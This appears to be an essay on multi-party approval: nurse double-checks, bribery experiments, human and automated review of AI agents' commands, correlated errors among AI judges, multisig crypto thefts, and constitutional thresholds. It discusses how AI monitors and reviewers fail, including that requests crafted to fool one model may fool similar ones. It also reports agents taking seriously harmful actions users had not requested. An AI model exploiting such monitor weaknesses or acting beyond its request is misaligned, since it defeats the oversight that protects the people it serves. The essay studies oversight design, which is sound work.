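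In a larger trial, published in 2026 by Johanna Westbrook's team at Macquarie University, the two checks were properly independent. In two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked doses with errors hidden among them. Each pair worked under both single and double checking, in random order. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, and each nurse had stayed as alert as when working alone, pairs would have caught 88.6%. The second check caught about a third of the errors that a single check would have missed, half as many as it would have caught in that case.

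The average hides a large difference between nurses:

| Nurses | Caught by single check | Caught by independent double check | Predicted if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Experienced nurses came close to the theoretical benefit. The newer nurses got no benefit, and their results declined slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. The trial found signs of social loafing, especially among the newer nurses, who detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. Perhaps they trusted the second nurse to find what they missed.

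Nurses on real wards rarely check independently. Westbrook's team had earlier watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital whose policy required independent checks for most drugs. Nurses checked independently in 1% of the cases where they were supposed to. In 93% they told each other what to expect, for example by naming the drug, which makes the second nurse likely to see what the first one saw. Where the policy applied, the error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. This is strong evidence that the checks nurses actually perform do little to prevent errors, but we can learn very little from it about independent checks.

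The same study found that when the policy left the choice to the nurses, the error rate was lower with a second check (29 per 100 doses) than without one (37). This may be because nurses who ask for a check are more careful, but a second check may also work better when someone has a reason to want it.

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Each check takes six to nine minutes, and patients wait longer for pain relief while their nurse looks for a colleague. Westbrook also cites an American intensive care unit that dropped mandatory checks for high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not rise there over 40 months and 4,417 children. But the article is a little one-sided about the simulation. It reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working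 in pairs, which seems to describe each nurse individually, since the pairs together caught more.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient safety organization, defends independent double checks. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* agrees that good studies are scarce but still recommends the checks if hospitals use them judiciously. Both sides favor fewer checks than many hospitals now require, and they differ mainly over whether any should be compulsory.

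Hospital staff also don't always do the checks. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses performed required checks from about 50% to almost 100% of the time. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague made checks harder, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's preparation. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with hospital staff, the median participant completed one of the seven items on the double-check list, and fewer than half checked the dose.

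A company that wants a useful second opinion on a deletion would therefore do better to have the approver look up what the command would delete, and write it down, before reading the engineer's description. It should avoid requests such as "please confirm that we can delete the old test database", because the approver then knows what they are expected to find.

### The four-eyes principle and corruption

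Nurses who check each other both want the patient to get the right drug, but approvers sometimes have a reason to approve the wrong thing. Partly to prevent bribery, banks and government offices rely on the *four-eyes principle*, which requires at least two people to take part in a decision. The idea is that a briber must corrupt both officials. If each would independently go along half the time, the briber would succeed a quarter of the time.

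*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora 2011) tested this with a game. A player acting as a firm offers a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter triples before it reaches the official. The official can reject the bribe, or accept it and then decide whether to do the firm a favor. Doing the favor costs the official 4 units, earns the firm 16 and costs the public 24. The public's loss was real money, taken from payments to other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders.

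In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two officials had to decide together. In one version of the joint decision, each official received the full tripled bribe, so each had as much to gain as an official deciding alone. If the two disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto the corrupt deal.

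Adding a second official made corruption more common. A bribe works only if the firm and the official trust each other, because no court will enforce the deal. The messages suggest that pairs of officials were better at working out that returning the firm's favors would earn them more over ten rounds with the same partner, and that talk of profit displaced concern for the public. The veto had little effect because officials who might have used it tended to change their minds during the discussion.

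Later experiments had less negative results. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side. Adding that person made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. In *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle* (Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues, 2024), over 860 students and finance professionals played a game in which a "robber" could take any share of the money belonging to 16 other people. Some robbers decided alone and others had to agree with a partner over a text chat. Pairs took about as much as individuals, and the average was about 69% for students and 65% for professionals.

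The stakes in these games were small, and no player risked a job or a prison sentence. The robbers in Bachler and colleagues' game also broke no rule. Still, the pairs could act only if the second person agreed, as the four-eyes principle requires, and this didn't make them more honest. In both Schikora's and Bachler's games, the second person shared in the profits and could talk to the first before deciding.

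A separate monitor seems to do better. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present, because people expected the monitor to expose them. This is a reason to choose a second approver for a risky deletion who is outside the engineer's team, gains nothing from the project and has to answer for the approval afterwards.

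### Approval fatigue in 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence about people approving an AI agent's actions comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026 and describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Claude Code had previously asked users to approve commands one at a time, and the study tested whether an automated check would do better.

A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved the agent's commands as it worked. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check.

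Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%. In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the human had approved, and in 6 cases the human blocked one that the check had allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
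| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers missed 910, the check missed 116, and both missed 110. If their errors had been independent, the expected number missed by both would be 910 × 116 ÷ 1,053, or about 100. The small difference matters if a person is meant to catch what the software misses, because testers blocked only 5% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If both had to approve every command, they would stop 943, which is 6 more than the check alone.

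A second human would not have helped much either. Each tester approved the dangerous command 86.4% of the time, so two independent testers would both approve it about 75% of the time. Matching the automated check would take about 15 independent testers, each with a veto. The testers were paid and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

The testers also got worse as they went on. Early in a session, they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked only about 5%. At that rate, two independent testers would both approve a dangerous command about 90% of the time. The automated check performed equally well throughout. The testers' decline is approval fatigue, and it can affect two approvers at once if they work through the same long queue.

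Real users behave similarly, approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of single requests.

Attention doesn't explain all of that difference. Most single commands are harmless, so approving nearly all of them may be correct, and people often reject a plan because they would have done the job differently. But people who reject two plans in five are evidently reading them. A request to delete a company's backups should reach its approvers more like a plan, rarely and with an explanation, than like one of dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

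The study has several limits. Anthropic sells the product and published the results to explain why it was changing the default. The testers didn't know the code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared, while an engineer looking at a command aimed at the company's own database would probably pay more attention. The dangerous command also arrived among dozens of routine ones, which made it especially hard for a human reviewer to catch. The study measured only missed dangers, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The case for Anthropic's check therefore also depends on the low rate of wrong refusals in the company's earlier tests.

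Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm, but the two results agree. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems.

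The study therefore shows that a human is poor at approving routine commands, which is a good reason to let software handle those. It does not measure how well two people would do if they saw three requests a year, each of which could destroy the company's records, and nobody seems to have run that experiment.

### Are AI reviewers independent?

If software is better than people at reading routine commands, a company might replace both human approvers with AI models, perhaps from different developers. The models would never get tired, and a second one would cost very little, but both might make the same mistakes.

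*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The models a company would most want as approvers are therefore the most likely to make the same mistakes.

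One way to express this is to ask how many independent voters a panel is really worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If their errors are uncorrelated, *k* approvers are worth *k* independent voters, and if their errors are perfectly correlated, they are worth one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this measure to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent voters. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6.

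When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time when they all agreed. Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may be a minority opinion. But even on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent voters. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

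Kohli's panel included some fairly old models, such as GPT-4o. In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested newer ones for their paper *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three models were worth 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from competing companies. A panel of ten weaker judges, built from five smaller models whose weights anyone can download, was worth 3.5.

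These numbers give an estimate of how often two approvers would both be wrong, if a wrong choice between answers is a fair stand-in for a wrong approval. Suppose each frontier model makes the wrong decision 8% of the time. Two models would both be wrong 0.6% of the time if their errors were independent, but nearly 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.56, so the second model would catch less than half of the first one's errors.

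A much weaker second reviewer might remove more errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the frontier models and the smaller ones. The smaller models were wrong about a third of the time, but a frontier model and a small one would be wrong together less than 4% of the time. However, the small model would also veto about a third of the good requests. That might be tolerable if such requests were rare and a veto only sent them to a human.

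It is unclear how to get a reviewer that is both accurate and independent. Using a model from a different developer is not enough, since Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three of Google's Gemini models did with each other. Using a different kind of system may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialized "decision models" it tested.

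None of these studies used questions or pairs of answers designed to fool the judges. Kohli notes that the correlation may differ in tasks such as code review, which the study did not test. Errors could well be more alike when someone writes a request to get past AI reviewers, since a trick that works on one model may well work on another trained in a similar way.

Human approvers are more independent of one another than models are, though by less than might be expected. On Kohli's sentence questions, groups of ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent voters, about twice as many as the nine models. Human approvers lose that advantage if they all read the same AI summary before deciding. If two managers approve a deletion because the same assistant told each of them it was safe, both approvals rest on one opinion. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could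 AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar point about institutions, whose failures may become correlated if they depend on shared models.

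## Multi-signature control of money and computer systems

Software can block an action until enough people have approved it, so the rule doesn't depend on people choosing to follow it. The underlying principle is *separation of privilege*, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. Different people or organizations can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the two-person rule for nuclear weapons as examples.

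Banks apply a similar idea to their staff through *separation of duties*, which means splitting a transaction into steps and giving them to different people. One employee enters a payment and another releases it. In purchasing, one person orders the goods, another confirms that they arrived, and a third pays the invoice. A buyer who wants to steal by ordering goods that don't exist needs help from someone in the warehouse. This can work better than a plain second signature because each person looks at different evidence, as when the warehouse worker counts crates instead of just rereading the order.

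Requiring several approvers loses much of its benefit when they all look at the same screen. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but instead sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. The bank required three people to approve the payment, and all three did. They wrongly believed that changing one setting in the payment software would keep the loan principal inside the bank, but they needed to change three.

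### Separate signatures, split secrets and joint signatures

A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In a *multi-signature* system, each signer has a separate private key, and the wallet or server stores a list of public keys and a threshold, such as two of five. Signers sign the same transaction, and the software carries it out once it counts enough valid signatures from keys on the list. The signatures also leave a record of whose keys were used to approve each transaction.

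Sometimes there is only one secret to protect, such as the key that decrypts a company's backups. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) gives the best-known way to divide such a secret among several people. It begins with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open together, but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, because each possible group of five needs a different lock that none of its members can open. Each scientist would carry 252 keys, one for each group of five among the other ten.

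*Shamir secret sharing* uses geometry instead of padlocks. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three employees should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. Each employee gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine a straight line, so the first two employees can calculate that the slope is (13 − 10) ÷ (2 − 1) = 3 and that the secret, the value of y when x is zero, is 10 − 3 = 7. An employee with only the point (1, 10) can't work out the secret, because a line through that point could lead to any value.

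With ordinary numbers, one point might still reveal something about the secret. If everyone knows that the slope is positive, for example, someone who holds (1, 10) can tell that the secret is below 10. Shamir therefore replaces each number with its remainder after division by a prime. If the prime is 17, the three points stay the same, and a fourth employee would get (4, 2), since 7 + 3 × 4 = 19 leaves a remainder of 2. If the slope is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, then to someone who holds one share, the secret is also equally likely to be any of those numbers. A rule that needs three people uses a parabola, and one that needs *k* people uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1.

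Shamir suggested using the scheme to sign company checks. Each executive carries a card with one share, and a machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the company's key, signs the check and destroys the key. A dishonest executive would need two accomplices. The machine stores no secrets between checks, but it briefly holds the whole key, so someone who tampered with it could copy the key and sign alone from then on.

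A *threshold signature* removes that moment, because the holders compute one signature jointly without rebuilding the key. In the example above, the secret equals twice the first share minus the second (2 × 10 − 13 = 7). Suppose signing meant multiplying the key by a number computed from the message, say 5, so that the correct signature is 7 × 5 = 35. The first holder publishes 10 × 5 = 50 and the second publishes 13 × 5 = 65. Anyone can then calculate the signature, 2 × 50 − 65 = 35. With ordinary multiplication, anyone could also divide by 5 to find the key, so real schemes use a form of multiplication that nobody knows how to reverse. The joint signature looks like a single person's, which is convenient for the system that checks it but can make it harder to find out afterwards who took part.

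### Approval before a command runs

Most companies can require a second person's approval without this mathematics. In *multi-party authorization*, a server holds a sensitive request, sends it to someone else for approval, and carries it out only if that person agrees. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes how this works at a large payment company.

A customer's administrator chooses which actions trigger the rule, such as refunds, changes to a bank account and invitations to new administrators. The administrator can limit the rule to refunds above a certain amount, or to bursts of requests, which would catch an employee who split one large refund into small ones. The approvers can be particular people or everyone with a certain role, and nobody can approve their own request.

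If the approver says yes, the system carries out the stored request automatically, so the requester can't get approval for one refund and then issue a different one. If the approver says no, the system doesn't carry out the request, and it logs the refusal so later approvers can find out about it. A request that nobody approves within 14 days expires.

Projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, can similarly require someone other than the author to approve a change before it joins the main version. They can also cancel an approval if the author edits the change afterwards. Without that setting, a programmer could get harmless code approved and then add code that no one has reviewed.

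The company in the running example could reasonably use a system like Stripe's. The engineer would ask to delete the database, the server would hold that exact command, and a colleague would have 14 days, or preferably fewer, to approve it. The engineer's own account must not be able to run the command directly, otherwise the engineer could skip the approval.

### Nine keys in four or five places

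Cryptocurrency has tested these rules harder than any other field, because thieves can steal hundreds of millions of dollars in minutes and usually can't be made to return it. The large thefts show how the rules fail but not how often they work, since attacks that honest signers stop seldom make the news.

The Ronin bridge moved money between Ethereum, a large *blockchain* (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly), and a smaller one built for the game Axie Infinity. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine *validators*, computers that check and sign transactions. Sky Mavis, the company that made the game, ran four of them. In November 2021, the organization that ran a fifth let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. When attackers broke into Sky Mavis in March 2022, they could therefore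 produce all five signatures. They took more than $600 million, and nobody noticed for six days.

The designers had assumed that five signatures would have to come from several organizations. If nine unconnected organizations had held one key each, and each had a 5% chance of a break-in, the chance of losing at least five keys would have been about 1 in 30,000. Because Sky Mavis alone could produce five signatures, the chance on the same assumption was 1 in 20. Sky Mavis later raised the threshold to eight of nine, which helped mainly because the signatures it could produce itself would no longer have been enough.

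An organization can deliberately create the same concentration with Shamir's scheme. If three shares are needed, a company could give its president three, each vice-president two and each executive one, so that the president can sign alone. That may be sensible for checks, but calling the rule "three of twelve" would then mislead an outsider about how many people must sign. Leaving the old permission in place at Ronin also broke another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, to be skeptical of any system that remembers old authorizations and to update them whenever someone's authority changes.

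### Signers who approved the wrong thing

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether, Ethereum's currency, from the exchange Bybit, in the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet, and the signers had their keys on separate devices. The thieves broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and changed the web page where Bybit's staff prepared transactions. The page showed a routine transfer, but the transaction sent to the signers' devices would replace the program controlling the wallet with one written by the thieves. The devices didn't show this in an easily readable form, and the signers approved it, so the thieves didn't need to steal the keys.

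Bybit had assumed that its signers were approving what they saw on the screen. The signers all relied on the same page, so this was a common-cause failure, and ten more signers using that page would probably have signed too. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to share as little machinery as possible between users applies well here. One signer who decoded the transaction with different software, on a computer that didn't load Safe's page, could have stopped the theft.

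Signing devices can also share a fault. White, in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*, reports losses from more than 300 devices apparently sold by one reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of them found an added chip and antenna that sent the owner's secret recovery phrase to the thieves. If a company bought all its signing devices from such a reseller, the thieves could collect every key.

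The 2026 case closest to Bybit is Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, which lost about $280 million on April 1, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Garcia (2026) reported in Fortune that industry experts suspected North Korea. Drift had a "Security Council" of five people, any two of whom could approve an action. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that the attackers tricked two members into signing transactions that handed over administrative control of the platform. A normal Solana transaction expires about 90 seconds after someone signs it. The attackers' transactions used a feature that lets people sign in advance, so they stayed valid until the attackers were ready.

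The security company Halborn adds that the council had moved to its two-of-five rule and dropped its timelocks only a few days before the theft. A delay might have given the members time to notice and reverse the attackers' change. The attackers made the platform accept a nearly worthless token as collateral at a price of $1, raised the withdrawal limits, and emptied the platform with 31 withdrawals in 12 minutes.

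Drift treated an old signature as evidence that a member still agreed. The Minuteman designers made a similar mistake when they let a suspended launch vote stay in force. An approval should expire soon and apply to one exact action, so that nobody can store it for later.

### Genuine keys and false withdrawals

Even careful signers can't help much if the system has already given them false information. The exchange Bitget lost more than $387 million in September 2026, the largest cryptocurrency theft of the year up to then. Grigera Naón (2026), in *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million*, reports the chief executive's explanation that the attackers stole no keys but tricked an internal approval system into treating fraudulent withdrawals as legitimate. Any extra signers after that step would have needed to check each withdrawal against the customer's own instructions, because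 the thieves had corrupted the exchange's records.

Earlier that month, someone took about 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from the Liquid Network. Liquid holds bitcoin and issues matching tokens that users can exchange for it. About 80 organizations operate the network, and about 15 of them verify transactions at any time, according to *Hackers steal $320M in bitcoin from Liquid Network* (Deutscher, 2026). Blockstream, the company behind the technology, said that nobody had compromised any of the keys that release funds. SideSwap, the service whose key released the bitcoin, blamed a bug in Liquid's software, Elements, that had created tokens with no bitcoin behind them. This account comes from The Hacker News' *Liquid Hackers Return 3,400 Bitcoin Taken via Elements Bug* (2026).

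If SideSwap is right, the safeguard failed because Liquid's fifteen operators, though separate organizations, used the same program to decide whether a token was genuine, so they would all accept the same forgery. The attackers returned 3,400 bitcoin the next day and kept the rest as a "bounty", so the loss was much smaller than it might have been.

The Chainflip theft is harder to explain. CoinLab's *Chainflip hack explained* dates it to November 21, 2026. Chainflip exchanges currencies between blockchains using a single signing key, which it replaces every three days. The key is divided among 150 validators, 100 of whom must take part in a signature. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* reports that the thief's transaction nevertheless carried a valid signature from that key. Chainflip says it has found out how the key was exposed but has not published the explanation.

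The thief probably did not break into 100 separately run machines within three days. A simpler explanation would be a flaw in the shared software or in the way the validators create each new key. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that protection which is "logically impossible to defeat" can create false confidence in the system around it. Nobody can recover a secret split by Shamir's method from too few shares, so a thief would do better to attack the places where people create, store and combine the shares.

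### Changing who the signers are

Bybit's signers and Drift's council members had signed a change in who controlled the money, which let the thieves take it without further signatures from them. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem with a user called O'Hara. To know whether O'Hara can open a file, one must check both whether O'Hara has permission now and whether O'Hara can change the permissions, or change who may change them, and so on.

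A company's two-person rule also depends on who can add an approver, lower the threshold or switch the rule off. If one administrator can do any of these alone, that person can get around the rule with an extra step. Stripe lets its customers require a second approval for creating, changing or deleting an approval rule, and for inviting an administrator. The approval for invitations stops one person from adding an accomplice or a second account of their own, but customers have to turn these protections on.

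Someone can also buy the signers' role. Neutron, a blockchain that had been winding down since June 2026, let holders of its token vote on changes to the applications running on it. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that an attacker spent $20,200 on enough tokens to win a vote and take control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The rules had worked as written, but the designers had assumed that buying a majority would cost more than it was worth, and this stopped being true after most people lost interest in the project.

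A company's list of approvers can become outdated in the same way when people change jobs. Someone should review it regularly, and a change to the list should be at least as hard to approve as the gravest action the people on it can authorize.

### Lost keys and absent signers

All these thefts are false authorizations, and adding signers is a natural response to them. But each extra required signature also makes it easier to lose access permanently. A bank can check a customer's identity and issue a new card, but on most blockchains nobody can restore access, so if too many keys are lost, the money can never be moved.

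Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and a separate 5% chance of being lost, and that what happens to one key has no effect on the others. The same formula that gives the error rate for independent approvers then gives the chance of each disaster:

| Rule | Thief gets enough keys | Owners lose access |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
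| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 14.26% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Requiring everyone's signature protects very well against theft, but one lost key or one refusal can then block every action. Shamir recommended making the number of shares, *n*, equal to 2*k* − 1, where *k* is the number needed, as in 2-of-3 and 3-of-5. The group can then lose *k* − 1 shares and still recover the secret, while a thief with *k* − 1 shares learns nothing about it. Shamir also warned that if every member of a group has a veto, any one of them can paralyze it. For example, a signer who has fallen out with the others can refuse to sign until they pay.

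A single fault can also lock out every signer at once. In November 2017 somebody took control of code shared by hundreds of Ethereum wallets from a company called Parity and deleted it, apparently by accident. Many of the wallets required several signatures, and together the wallets held more than 500,000 ether, then worth about $150 million. Every signer still had a working key, but the wallets could not move money without the deleted code. The owners asked for a change to Ethereum itself to release the funds, but its users never agreed to one.

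Blockchain operators sometimes intervene. After the Neutron attack, validators stopped Cosmos Hub, a connected network, for about 24 hours. Together with a pause at Neutron, this kept the attacker from getting away with more than $1.8 million. While the network was down, the validators agreed to move a large sum from the attacker's wallet to a multi-signature wallet that several companies control. Enough operators acting together could presumably also take money from someone who had done nothing wrong.

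In an ordinary company, a missing approver is usually only a nuisance. If nobody answers an engineer's request to delete the backups, the company keeps paying for storage until somebody does. Stripe's system emails a request only to approvers the company has named individually, so a rule that lets "any administrator" approve could leave a request waiting because nobody knows about it. Naming a few approvers and some substitutes is safer.

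Replacing an approver who has left takes more care. With Shamir's scheme, the company can issue new shares of the same secret, but any *k* people who kept their old shares could still combine them to rebuild it years later, so the company should change the secret itself. With an approval system, somebody must have the power to replace approvers, and an attacker who impersonates that person can choose the next one.

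## Supermajorities and unequal thresholds for different decisions

A second signature on a company's wallet mainly catches mistakes and theft, because the signers all want the money to go to the right place. A *supermajority* rule, which requires a fixed share of votes above half, also protects people who want something different from the rest. Suppose four of a company's seven directors work for a large investor and vote to sell that investor the company's factory at a low price. Nobody has made a mistake, and under majority rule four votes are enough. A two-thirds rule requires five, so the other three directors can block the sale or hold out for a better price. The rule only protects a minority large enough to block a vote, so two dissenting directors would still lose.

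### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out how high a threshold should be from the position of one group member, who faces two kinds of cost. The chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, is available on Econlib.

*External costs* are the harm that other people's decisions do to a member. They are highest when any one person can act for the whole group. If any resident could order road repairs at the town's expense, everyone would order too many, because each would get the whole benefit and pay only a small part of the bill. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because nobody would consent to their own loss.

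*Decision costs* are the time and bargaining it takes to reach agreement. They rise with the number of people who must agree, very steeply near unanimity. A group that needs only six of nine votes can ignore a member who asks for too much and turn to someone else. If it needs all nine, any member can gain by holding out, because the others can't proceed without that member's vote.

The best threshold is the one with the lowest total cost. For example, suppose that nine partners need *k* votes to act, so that up to 9 − *k* of them can lose. Suppose also that being outvoted costs a partner the equivalent of L hours of work, and that agreement takes one hour for each pair of partners who must come to terms. If everyone is equally likely to be on the losing side, each partner's expected cost is at most

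L × (9 − k) ÷ 9 + k(k − 1) ÷ 2

| Loss from being outvoted | 3 votes needed | 5 votes | 6 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 16.3 | 18.9 | 21.7 | 25.4 | 36 |
| 50 hours | 36.3 | 32.2 | 31.7 | 32.1 | 36 |
| 100 hours | 69.7 | 54.4 | 48.3 | 43.2 | 36 |

The nine partners do best to let any three of them act on a small matter, require six votes for a moderately serious one, and require all nine for a grave one. The formula does not account for a last partner who holds out, which would make unanimity harder to reach than the formula suggests.

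A group should therefore use different rules for different decisions. Sah and Stiglitz reached a similar conclusion by comparing the harm from different errors, but Buchanan and Tullock's argument holds even if nobody makes errors. They expected people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property. Their example was towns that need almost all the neighbors to consent before changing how an owner may use a plot of land. They found nothing special about a simple majority, and thought it unlikely to be the best rule for more than a few kinds of decision.

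They also noticed that the threshold affects which powers people will give a group. Someone who would never let a bare majority decide a matter might accept a group decision if it required a three-quarters majority.

The argument assumes that members don't know in advance which side they will be on. If the same four directors always vote together, the other three face a much higher risk of losing than the formula gives, and the four have no reason to agree to a higher threshold. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that their theory is of little use in a society with a permanent dominant bloc, which is where minorities most need protection.

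### Constitutions with several thresholds

Many countries use different thresholds for different parts of their constitutions. Dixon and Landau (2018), in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, describe a common pattern in which most provisions are fairly easy to change, a few are hard and some are impossible. They prefer this to a single moderate threshold, which may be too high for updating technical details, such as how regions share tax revenue, and too low to stop a president from abolishing term limits.

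South Africa's constitution has three tiers:

| What would change | Votes needed in the National Assembly | Provinces that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Most provisions | Two-thirds | None |
| The Bill of Rights and some provincial matters | Two-thirds | Six of nine |
| The founding values, such as equality and regular elections, and the rule for amending them | Three-quarters | Six of nine |

Canada has five tiers of procedure for amending its constitution. The default procedure requires approval from both houses of the national parliament and two-thirds of the provinces, which must together hold at least half the population. Changes to the monarchy, the makeup of the Supreme Court or the amendment procedure itself require approval from every province.

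California separates *amendments* to its constitution from *revisions*, which are more fundamental. Voters must approve both, but citizens can put an amendment on the ballot by petition, while a revision first needs approval from the state's politicians, for example by a two-thirds vote in the legislature. In June 2024 the state's supreme court unanimously removed from the ballot a measure that would have required voters to approve state tax increases. Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court removes anti-tax initiative from ballot* (2024) quotes the court's reasoning that voters were entitled to make these changes, but not by petition, because the changes would alter the state's basic plan of government too much.

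The same court had ruled in 2009 that voters could end same-sex marriage by petition, because this did not change how the government worked. Dixon and Landau think California has this backwards. Petitions are most useful for changing institutions, since politicians may block reforms that threaten their own power, and most dangerous when a majority uses them against a vulnerable minority. A company could make a similar mistake by requiring several approvals for whatever looks technically important, such as a change to the network, but only one for deleting customers' records.

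The US Constitution has a more precise protection for each state's equal vote in the Senate. An ordinary amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, but no state can lose its equal vote "without its Consent" (US Government Publishing Office [GPO], 2022). The other 49 states together cannot take a senator away from Wyoming. This is stronger protection than any larger majority, because the state that would bear the loss has a veto. A company could do the same by requiring the consent of the team whose data an engineer wants to delete.

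*Eternity clauses* make a provision impossible to amend, so they are non-delegable limits. Germany's protects human dignity, and France's protects the republican form of government. Richard Albert lists many other examples in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* (2022), including Turkey's flag and national anthem. These clauses leave open whether a country could remove the provision by replacing the whole constitution. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras wanted to hold a poll on a new constitution. His opponents said he really aimed to escape an eternity clause that limited presidents to one term, and the dispute ended in a military coup. Dixon and Landau suspect that the clause made the conflict worse by leaving the two sides without a procedure both could accept. Honduras's supreme court removed the term limit in 2015 despite the clause.

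### Enforcement and evasion

The protection often fails when somebody has to decide which threshold applies. Ecuador's constitution has detailed tiers of amendment procedures and requires the constitutional court to choose one for each proposal. When President Rafael Correa wanted to abolish presidential term limits, his opponents argued that such a basic change needed at least a referendum, which they thought they could win. Correa had a good deal of control over the courts, and the constitutional court allowed the easiest procedure, a vote in a congress he also controlled, partly reasoning that abolishing the limits gave voters more rights.

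This reasoning could also have made the limits very hard to restore, because any change that restricts rights requires Ecuador's most demanding procedure, an assembly to write a new constitution. When Correa's successor wanted the limits back, the court might well have ruled that restoring them took away the new right. He called a referendum before the court could decide, and voters approved the limits by a wide margin in 2018.

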